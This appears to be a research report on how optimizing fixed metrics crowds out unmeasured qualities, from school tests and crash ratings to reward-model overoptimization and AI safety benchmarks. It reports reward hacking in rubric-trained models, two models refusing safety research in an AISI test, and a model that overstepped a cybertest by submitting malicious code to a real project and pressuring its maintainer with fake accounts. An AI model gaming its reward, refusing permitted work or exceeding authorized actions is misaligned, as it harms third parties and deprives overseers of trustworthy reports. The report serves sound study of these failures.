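The No Child Left Behind Act, which President Bush signed in January 2002, required every US state to test students each year and report whether schools were making adequate progress. The pressure was mainly on reading and mathematics. Schools that repeatedly fell short faced sanctions, including possible closure.

The law applied nationwide, but it changed less in states that had already introduced similar systems in the 1990s. *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices* (Dee, Jacob and Schwartz, 2013) used these states as a comparison group. It drew on about 27,400 teachers' reports of their weekly hours, from four national surveys between 1993–94 and 2007–08. The table gives its estimates of the law's effect by 2008, relative to a state that had adopted its own system in 1997. The figures in minutes are based on the assumption that teachers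 spent 21.8 hours a week on the four subjects, the average before the law.

| Subject | Share of time, 1999–2000 | Effect of the law | Minutes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and English | 47.6% | +2.3 points | +30 |
| Mathematics | 26.1% | +1.3 points | +17 |
| Science | 12.5% | −1.7 points | −22 |
| Social studies | 13.7% | −1.9 points | −25 |

Science and social studies each lost about a seventh of their time. The estimates for individual subjects are uncertain, and the one for mathematics could be due to chance, but the combined shift toward reading and mathematics was statistically clear. Total time on the four subjects did not change significantly.

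In the Center on Education Policy's survey *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools*, 28% of districts reported cutting science, by an average of 75 minutes a week, and 36% reported cutting social studies, by an average of 76 minutes. Averaged across all districts, including those that made no cuts, the reductions were 21 minutes for science and 27 for social studies, very close to the estimates from Dee and colleagues.

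In earlier work, Dee and Jacob had estimated that fourth graders' mathematics scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They used a national test that carried no consequences for schools, so the gain was not just a result of cheating or of drilling students for the official exam, both of which other researchers had documented. But they found no improvement in fourth-grade reading, the subject that gained the most teaching time, so the extra time does not explain the pattern of results very well. Schools in the affected states also spent about \$570 more per student, which may have helped.

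Less teaching time did not necessarily mean less learning. In *Under Pressure*, Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz compared very similar schools that faced different risks of failing under their states' rules. The pressure from that risk had positive or neutral effects on achievement in science, as in reading and mathematics. The comparison would miss any effect the law had on all schools alike.

The main weakness of the study by Dee and colleagues is that the two groups of states may have diverged for reasons other than the law. Household income, for instance, appeared to rise in the affected states when the law took effect, though adjusting for this made little difference to the results on teaching time. Congress replaced the law in 2015 with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which kept the annual tests but gave states more say over what happens to schools with poor results.

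### Crash tests on one side of the car

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that US car insurers fund, introduced a crash test in which a car hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour with only the outer 25% of its front, on the driver's side. The impact misses most of the structure that protects people in other frontal crashes. Most models did badly at first. By 2016, carmakers had strengthened the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a "good" rating.

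The IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. One performed at a good level, three were acceptable, two were marginal and one was poor. In the worst performer, the Toyota RAV4, the crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and the door opened. Two SUVs that looked the same on both sides also did substantially worse on the passenger's side.

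The engineers tested both sides of the same models, so differences between models cannot explain the results. Small gaps could be due to normal variation between crashes, or to the steering wheel and pedals, whose supports brace the driver's side. Neither is likely to account for a 13-inch gap. The engineers also ran an older test, with a 40% overlap, on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, and both did well. Carmakers sell many of the same designs in countries that drive on the left, where other organizations run the 40% test on the right side of the car. Only IIHS ran the 25% test, and it did so only on the left side.

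Carmakers seem to have neglected the passenger side. IIHS had no passenger-side results from before 2012, but nothing suggests that carmakers weakened that side to strengthen the driver's side. IIHS had encouraged them to improve the driver's side first if that let them upgrade more models quickly. Passengers may have been no worse off than before, but a good rating could mislead buyers who took it as evidence about the whole car.

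IIHS began rating the passenger's side in October 2017. *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) reported that none of the first midsize cars rated had a poor or marginal structure on that side. In April 2018, five of seven small SUVs earned good passenger-side ratings, and IIHS by then required at least an acceptable one for its top award (FenderBender, 2018). The improvement from one in seven to five in seven is encouraging, but the two groups may not have contained the same models. Carmakers had also known since 2016 that the ratings might be coming, so some may have made changes before the first official test.

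### Gains, losses and speed of correction

The last column of the table counts the years from the start of each scheme to its first major correction.

| Case | Reward | Result on what the metric covered | Result outside the metric | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia care | Public scores, with bonuses at some hospitals | More antibiotics for diagnosed patients, but no clear effect on deaths | 39% more misdiagnosis at one hospital, but no clear national change | 5 |
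| British family doctors | Up to 25% of income | 6.1 points above trend after one year, 0.7 after three | On trend after one year, 1.9 points below after three | 10 |
| US schools | Sanctions | Mathematics up 0.23 standard deviations, reading unchanged | 47 fewer minutes a week for science and social studies | 13 |
| Car safety | Published ratings and awards | Nearly three-quarters of 97 redesigned vehicles rated good | Six of seven SUVs less than good on the passenger's side | 5 |

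The units are too different for a strict ranking, but the car ratings had the best results. Carmakers made large improvements on the tested side, and no evidence shows a loss on the other side. The four-hour rule did worst, because its benefit to patients remains unproven. Schools and family doctors fall in between, with modest but fairly well-documented losses in what the metrics didn't measure.

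The results also depend on when researchers measure them. A study of British practices that ended after one year would have found a substantial gain and no loss in care that carried no payment. After three years, most of the gain had gone and a small loss had appeared in the unpaid care. If limited staffing were the only cause of crowding out, the problem should have eased over time, because practices could hire more people. Doran and colleagues suggest that practices increasingly concentrated on the patients who brought in money.

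How quickly an organization corrected its metric depended partly on who had to agree. IIHS owns its test and began rating the passenger's side just 16 months after publishing the problem. The National Quality Forum changed the pneumonia measure about three years after public reporting began, but the payment rule used the old version for another 20 months. Reforming the school law required an act of Congress. All of these corrections came faster than those to BLEU, or about as fast as NIST's first correction of its password estimate. One reason may be that doctors, parents and insurers could see the effects for themselves.

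### What carries over to AI labs

The size of the reward is the most important difference. An AI company would face the same pressure as a British practice if a quarter of its revenue depended on its scores. Neither the OECD catalogue nor New York's hiring law attaches a reward like that to good scores. A better comparison for these metrics is public reporting of antibiotic timing, where national data showed little change in doctors' behavior. A European standard could create much more pressure if developers had to meet it to sell their systems in the EU. Customers may also reward high benchmark scores, with or without a regulator, but how much is unknown.

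Doran and colleagues listed other features of the British scheme that may have affected the neglect of care that earned no payment. Its wide range of targets and lack of financial penalties probably limited this neglect, while large payments and on-screen reminders during appointments probably increased it. An AI lab could reproduce the effect of the reminders if it ran an official test automatically on every new version of a model, showing engineers that score every day, but showed them an honesty score only twice a year.

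An AI safety test could have much the same flaw as the pneumonia score. If a regulator scores chatbots on the share of dangerous requests they refuse, a chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score, just as a hospital could by giving everyone antibiotics. A similar remedy would be to count the harmless requests that the chatbot refuses as well. The car tests suggest a different risk, that if the regulator tests only in English, a lab could fix the chatbot's behavior in English and leave it unchanged in other languages.

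Other features carry over to AI less well. Clinical guidelines recommended the unpaid tests to family doctors, and years of records showed how often the doctors did them. AI labs have no comparably settled list of honesty tests, and outsiders cannot see most of their records. Researchers could also average over 148 practices, whereas only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so one company's reorganization could be mistaken for the effect of a metric. In Britain, the loss took three years to appear, and a loss that slow would be hard to trace in AI because developers replace their models every few months.

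A growing budget does not always prevent crowding out. American schools had extra money but still shifted teaching time, because the school day did not get longer. The equivalent limit in a lab may be the time of a few senior researchers.

Finally, these studies mostly measured where people put their effort, whereas training an AI model to raise one score can make its other properties worse. A teacher who spends more time on reading doesn't make students forget science, and strengthening the driver's side of a car doesn't weaken the passenger's side. Estimates from hospitals, schools and carmakers don't include losses caused by improving something else, so they may understate the harm an AI metric could do.

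## Controlled experiments on optimizing a fixed metric

Researchers who study hospitals or schools have to estimate what would have happened without the metric. Experimenters can choose whom to reward, for what and when. Economists have done this with factory workers. Computer scientists have done something similar with AI models, training them on one score while tracking another that isn't used in training.

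### Bonuses in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) tested Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory on 126 workers at five electronics and clock factories in Fujian, China. The workers did simple jobs such as packing alarm devices. Managers counted each worker's output but checked the quality of at most 5% of the goods and kept no record of who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit.

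Each session lasted about three days. After a baseline period, the researchers randomly chose half the workers to receive a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. In the next round the groups switched. The target averaged 24% above baseline output, and the bonuses came to about 40% of base pay.

Workers produced 16.2% more with the bonus than with the encouraging letter, and their defect rate rose by 72.4%, though defects were still rare. The average rate was 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus, an increase of a third, or four more defects for every 1,000 chances to make one. The p-value for this increase was 0.06, so it could have been due to chance.

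The 72.4% comes from a model that adjusts for differences between workers and uses the logarithm of the defect rate. Workers made no defects in about a quarter of the hours, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny number to every rate. This makes a change from no defects to one look like an enormous percentage increase. They report that the size of the added number did not matter, but the direction of the effect is still more certain than its size. Output rose even after subtracting the defective work, so the factories may not have been worse off.

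The effects differed greatly between factories that paid a flat hourly wage and those that already paid by the piece.

| Base pay | Effect of the bonus on output | Effect on the defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate | +3.7% | Not statistically significant |

In the journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) likewise report a statistically significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage. Their explanation is that piece-rate workers were already close to their limit, so the bonus changed little. The study did not randomize workers between flat wages and piece rates, because the factories had already chosen how to pay, and the jobs also differed. If the explanation is right, an official reward for a benchmark that AI labs already compete on would do little good or harm, but a reward for a score they previously had no reason to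 pursue could shift much more effort.

Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, found a contrary result, with workers on piece rates producing better work than workers on a flat wage. They suggest that workers are unsure how well an employer can check quality, and take a piece rate as a sign that the employer can check it well. Workers who believe this have a reason to be careful even though they aren't paid for quality.

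Other experiments that Hong and colleagues review also suggest that observation matters. In one of the same factories, an earlier bonus for quantity did not lower quality in jobs where managers could see the quality of the work. When an economics journal paid its referees to submit reports on time, they became faster without giving the editor worse recommendations. But their reports to authors, who didn't know the referees' identities, became slightly shorter. In Kenya and India, performance pay for teachers improved the results it rewarded without harming other results. A regulator that rewards labs for their bias scores might therefore protect honesty somewhat by letting outsiders inspect the labs' honesty tests, even if nobody can yet turn those tests into a reliable score.

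### Optimizing against a reward model

Because AI developers cannot ask people to rate every answer a model gives during training, they have people compare pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then optimize the main model for the reward model's score. The reward model is a fixed metric with known imperfections, which makes it useful for studying Goodhart effects.

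Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers push this score too far. They used OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family, which are now very old. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they had a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people's true preferences and label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimized answers against the small models' scores, and recorded how the large model scored the results.

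The simplest method they tested was best-of-$n$, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As $n$ grows, the chosen answers become less typical of the original model. A standard measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-$n$ is usually calculated as

$$KL = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Gao and colleagues defined $d$ as the square root of the divergence and found that the true score, measured from the starting model's average, followed

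$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is how quickly the true score rises at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly further optimization reduces it. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The true score rises to 1.875 at $d = 2.5$ and peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$. It then falls to 1.875 at $d = 7.5$ and to 0, its starting value, at $d = 10$. The reward model's score keeps rising for much longer, so a developer who watched only that score would have no reason to stop when the true score peaks.

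These values are illustrative. Reaching $d = 5$ by best-of-$n$ would take about 200 billion answers to each question. The experiment went up to $n = 60{,}000$, where $d$ is about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, so the results for larger $n$ tested its predictions.

They also used reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The true score again rose and then fell, this time following $R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$. Larger reward models held up better under optimization. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point had no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping early.

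Random error alone would not normally produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to unusual answers of a kind the reward model was never trained on. They considered their models too weak for adversarial Goodhart, and warned that their formulas might fail for a model that can manipulate its reward. The experiment also leaves out mistakes in human judgment, because it treated the stand-in for human judges as correct by definition.

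### Whether newer training methods avoid the problem

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the main model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality. A quadratic curve in $d$ fits about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

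Another approach is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model as the main model changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues predicted that $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the final true score, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports broadly consistent results from simulations, in which over-optimization shrank with each round but the improvement began to level off after three.

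Collecting more data at the start has diminishing returns too. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a stand-in with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score that optimization could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of that rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in some of the tests, but growth is very slow under either rule. Like Gao and colleagues, they used no human labels, and they selected among stored answers instead of training the main model.

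### Training on a published list of criteria

For tasks without a single correct answer, many developers now train models against a rubric, a list of criteria that another AI model checks. A medical rubric might give points for mentioning a drug's side effects and for saying when to see a doctor. Rubrics resemble official metrics more closely than reward models do, because people write down the criteria.

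In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using the inexpensive GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

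If one judge were stricter than the other by a constant amount, their scores would differ, but one would not fall while the other rose. The researchers also tried ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut would work every time. Ignoring about half the criteria reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4.

A rubric score can mislead because the judge applies the criteria badly or because the criteria leave something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes. They first looked at criteria that a model had just begun to satisfy, according to the training judge, and measured how often a panel of three stronger judges unanimously disagreed. In medicine, this rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and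 21% with a strong one.

The stronger judge also prevented the fall on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

However, a stronger judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The table gives the average changes, judged without the rubric on a seven-point scale.

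| Quality of the answers | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. The trained model wrote longer answers with more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with different weights, so they cannot say how much of the decline this imbalance caused. No doctors judged overall quality either. The panel had agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but on individual criteria, which are easier to judge than overall quality.

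Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the worry about properties missing from an official list. The training that made the answers more complete also made them less accurate, even though nobody moved effort away from accuracy the way teachers in American schools had moved time away from science.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an even starker result from a smaller experiment with a legal model. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, while the training score improved. In a larger test at the end of training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly beforehand, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

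These experiments show that the pattern persists under current training methods, at least for fairly small models. The models trained on medical and science rubrics had 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have. Frontier labs can also afford better judges, which helped in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. The two rubric studies are not fully independent, since the data company Scale AI was behind one and employed many of the researchers on the other.

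### When a flawed score does no harm

Prolonged training with a flawed scoring system does not always lower a model's quality, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of this research, presents an eventual decline as a general rule. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a score that is always too high by the same amount. Such a score still ranks every answer correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no damage. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis in which quality could improve steadily, fall immediately, or fall and then recover, depending on the errors in the score.

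*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward model's important errors are those it makes in ranking the best answers. Suppose a reward model reliably identifies the top tenth of answers but ranks the answers within that tenth at random. Picking its top-ranked answer out of ten would work well. Picking from a thousand would work only slightly better, because most of the extra choice is among answers ranked at random. If the model instead ranked the longest answers in the top tenth highest, and these were padded with errors, picking from a thousand could be worse than picking from ten.

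To look for such errors, a standards body could have a team optimize a system for the metric, then ask experts who have not seen the scores to compare the optimized system with the original. Yang and Mahmoud ran much the same test with AI judges instead of experts.

### Robustness within a fixed distance

Image recognition has a longer history of optimizing a precisely defined metric, norm-bounded robustness, which measures accuracy under limited changes to the input. ISO/IEC's formal methods often address this kind of robustness. A digital color image stores three numbers for each pixel, each from 0 to 255. The usual limit for small color photographs, written 8/255, lets an attacker raise or lower every number by up to 8, about 3% of the range. People barely notice such changes, but they can make an unprotected network misclassify nearly every image.

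Testers can rarely try every permitted change, so they measure accuracy under the best attack they have. Most attacks use the network's gradient, which describes how a slight change in each input number affects the output. Some defenses raised the measured accuracy by making the gradient useless. Rounding the input does this because a slight change then usually has no effect, so the attack has no direction to follow. Larger changes that fool the network still exist, so the network is no safer against an attacker who finds them by other means.

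In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which make it hard for gradient-based attacks to find inputs that fool the model. The researchers designed new attacks that defeated six of these defenses completely and one partially. One technique was to replace a rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. The published scores were correct for the attacks the developers had tried, but they were poor measures of robustness. A standard that specified a fixed set of attacks would have the same weakness as soon as someone invented a better attack.

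Robustness also depends on how the standard measures distance. The 8/255 limit applies to each number separately. Another common limit applies to the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. That limit is 0.5 when each number runs from 0 to 1. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, more than three times the second limit. Changing a single number by 0.5 meets the second limit but is about 16 times what the first allows. A network can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

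Training a network to resist one type of change can even make it less resistant to another. In 2019 Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved that, in a simple statistical setting, some trade-off between resistance to different types of change is unavoidable. They found similar trade-offs in networks that recognize handwritten digits and small photographs. Networks trained against several types of change at once did not resist each type as well as networks trained against that type alone. In the model of a lab with two properties, this trade-off is a positive $\gamma$ that comes from the technology, so hiring more engineers would not remove it.

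A high score under deliberate attack is also weak evidence of reliability in ordinary use. In 2020 Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. They found that robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones, such as a new collection of photographs. The study compared existing models rather than running an experiment, and it is old for this field. A norm-bounded score may still be useful where someone has a motive to tamper with images, but a standard that called it simply "robustness" would overstate what it measures.

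### From a training run to an official standard

Together, these experiments show that over-optimization can occur and that optimizing one score can damage properties it doesn't measure. None of the researchers randomly assigned an official standard to some developers and withheld it from others, so a regulator cannot learn from their results how often publishing a metric causes such damage.

The main difference between these experiments and the use of an official metric is how strongly models are optimized for the score. In the reward-model and rubric experiments, researchers trained models directly on the score and often continued after quality peaked. A lab may calculate an official score only after training, or use it to choose among a few finished versions of a model, which is much weaker optimization. It may also stop when its other tests get worse. Optimization could become nearly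 as strong as in the experiments if a lab built the official test into its training and a valuable contract depended on the result.

Randomizing a standard among the few companies that build frontier models would be impractical, but researchers could run a smaller experiment. They could give many teams the same base model and ask each team to make it more honest. They would show a published honesty metric to a random half of the teams and pay that half according to their scores. Afterward, they could test every model for honesty and other properties that no team expected them to measure, much as the inspectors secretly checked the goods in Fujian.

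## What AI developers measure, and whether alignment is crowded out

Nobody has run an experiment on AI labs to test whether official metrics draw effort away from alignment. The evidence comes mostly from what developers and outside evaluators publish about their tests.

### A count of 195,000 benchmark questions

The most detailed survey is *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), which compares popular benchmarks with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can follow the Code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The final Code specifies four systemic risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, 2025). The Code also lists capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) that bear on these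 risks.

Prandi and colleagues read public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They kept five that could be relevant to the Code's risks and added Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test that the documents did not include. Experts then labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities each tested. Three AI models labelled the same sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched the experts' most closely, so the researchers used it to label all 194,955 questions. The Code does not connect these labels to its risks, so the researchers decided themselves which labels belonged to which risk.

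| Risk | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

Manipulation scores so high because it includes every question that could reveal a false answer or a bias. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. The count of 844 questions on loss of control is generous, because Gemini labelled 813 of them as testing misalignment with human intent, and most of those ask about ethical theories. A model could answer them all correctly and still ignore an instruction to stop. Excluding all 813 leaves 31 questions, or about one in 6,300.

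Some of the labels look wrong. Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number as testing a tendency to make things up. The exam asks for expert answers in academic subjects, so it is hard to see how it could test a tendency to cause harm. The experts had labelled only 30 of its questions, too few to expose much of the problem. Questions from the exam make up more than half of the count for weapons. The zeros are more trustworthy, because for a zero to be wrong, Gemini would have had to miss every relevant question.

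The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported using SecureBio, a biosecurity test, but Prandi and colleagues left it out of their count. They acknowledge that companies also commission confidential tests from outside evaluators. The number of questions is a poor measure of effort, because a computer can grade thousands of multiple-choice answers in minutes, while an evaluator may spend days on one test of an AI agent. The survey is good evidence that six well-known public benchmarks do little to test for loss of control, and weaker evidence that developers don't test for it.

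Prandi and colleagues write that the dominance of questions about false answers, bias and reliability "crowds out" the evaluation of other risks, but a count from a single date cannot establish that. Researchers had published five of the six benchmarks by 2022, before NIST released its AI framework and the EU adopted the AI Act, so those documents did not cause the gaps.

### Safety scores that track general ability

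A benchmark that developers use for safety or alignment may mostly measure how capable a model is. To check for this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They combined the 12 scores into one by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ. This single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation,

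$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, assuming no ties. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, the sum is 2 and $\rho$ is 0.9. A value near 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are benchmarks of alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench, in which an AI judge rates answers to 80 conversational questions, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. Chatbot Arena, in which people vote between answers from two anonymous models, had a correlation of 0.62. The benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the "alignment" scores were about as closely tied to general ability as an ordinary test of knowledge or reasoning. A developer could raise them by training a larger model and present the result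 as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. If a regulator rewarded such a score, labs would get credit for work they were going to do anyway.

A benchmark with a high correlation may still be good, because more capable models may really be better at doing what people ask. A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would have a correlation near zero. The models ranged from tiny to very large, and differences in size probably explain much of the correlation. Among a few frontier models of similar ability, safety training could affect the ranking more.

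Newer work suggests that some safety scores can change independently of capability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents trained small models to do better on benchmarks for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The researchers rejected any training method that significantly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Scores improved for all ten failures after about half an hour of training on a single chip. So little training is unlikely to have made the models much more capable in general. Chen and colleagues targeted particular failures, so their result is compatible with Ren and colleagues' earlier finding about how scores usually change from one model to another.

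Safety scores can also depend on trivial formatting details. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) took 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, whose categories come from government regulations and company policies. They put each request into 20 formats, which differed in details such as punctuation and capitalization, and gave them to 11 models. Refusal rates varied by at least 5 percentage points between formats for most models, and by 20 points for Mixtral 8x7B. If the pass mark were 90%, a model whose refusal rate ranged from 87% to 92% could pass or fail depending on the format.

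Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators should not rely on benchmarks at all. They contrast AI tests with car crash tests, where physics lets engineers expect a car that survives a fast crash to survive a slower one. But the results for the passenger's side show that even crash tests generalize only to a limited extent. The models in the study were also fairly small. A regulator could require tests in several formats and count the worst result, which would address differences in wording but not every other difference between a test and actual use.

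### AILuminate and the route into ISO

AILuminate, from MLCommons, is the closest thing to an industry-wide safety score. It measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm, privacy and hate, and converts the result into one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025), the paper that introduced version 1.0, lists contributors from Meta, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the European Commission's AI Office. That range of contributors makes wide acceptance more likely, but some companies also helped write a test that may be used to grade their own products.

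AILuminate's history supports the case for starting early. MLCommons released a trial version, 0.5, in 2024. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that, while building it, the developers found problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them for version 1.0, which also came out in 2024. NIST took 13 years to first correct the password estimate. MLCommons could move faster because it controlled the test and no law depended on the trial version.

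MLCommons also has a route into international standards through its liaison status with SC 42. If SC 42 cited AILuminate in a standard, as it cites its own classification metrics in the draft on robustness, countries would still have to approve the text. MLCommons can now revise AILuminate as it likes, but being cited in an approved standard would make the benchmark harder to change, unless the standard let users switch to newer versions.

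AILuminate tests how a system answers people who ask for harmful or sensitive content. Little of it concerns alignment in the sense used here, so an AI agent could earn the top grade and still misreport its own work or exceed its instructions on a harmless task.

### Tests that no catalogue asks for

AI developers describe their tests in system cards, which they publish alongside new models, and increasingly in separate risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to misalignment in high-stakes settings. It argues, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

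Outside groups test for alignment too. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the risk from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In METR's *June 2026 progress report*, evaluators rate incidents on two scales: how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and how deceptive it was. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues report no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to take part in safety-related research. A metric that counted only sabotage would have given those two models a perfect score, even though their refusals could also slow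 the research.

The table compares such tests with the official documents described in earlier sections.

| Property | Tests by developers and evaluators | Official documents |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Benchmarks such as BBQ, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both used | Formulas in ISO/IEC's report and the OECD catalogue, and a required ratio in New York |
| Honesty | METR's scale of deceptiveness and benchmarks of deception | No metric found in searches of the OECD catalogue |
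| Staying within authorized tasks | METR's scale of overreach and counts of unsanctioned actions | A draft SC 42 test that suits only systems with few possible outputs |
| Sabotage of safety research | AISI's coding tests | No metric in the NIST, SC 42 or OECD documents discussed here |
| Evading oversight | Anthropic's argument about hidden capabilities | Named in the EU Code as a capability to assess, without a metric |

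Official lists have precise formulas for bias but little for the other four properties. Developers and evaluators work on all five, but much of their alignment evidence consists of arguments and case studies. A reader can check Anthropic's reasoning but cannot easily compare its models with Google's. A common metric is supposed to make that comparison easier.

Some of the most serious evidence about alignment comes from tests designed to measure something else. In July 2026, AISI was measuring the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, with internet access switched on and safeguards off. The model was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted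 malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no harm resulted. Someone who looked only at the model's hacking score would have missed this behavior, because finding it required separately examining how the model had pursued its task.

### Displacement, neglect or difficulty

Three facts fit the claim that official metrics crowd out alignment. Official lists contain few alignment metrics. NIST's readiness tiers favor older properties such as bias, so the gap could grow as committees work through the topics in order. Skilled evaluators are also scarce, which makes $\gamma$ positive in the model of a lab with two properties.

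Anthropic's search for earlier incidents shows how scarce evaluators' time is. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models got into other organizations' real systems during tests. Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 records of model activity, but that search missed a set of records that included the fourth case. A later automatic scan covered 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. People could not have read more than a tiny fraction of them. If a regulator required the same evaluators to produce a new list of scores, they would have less time for such investigations.

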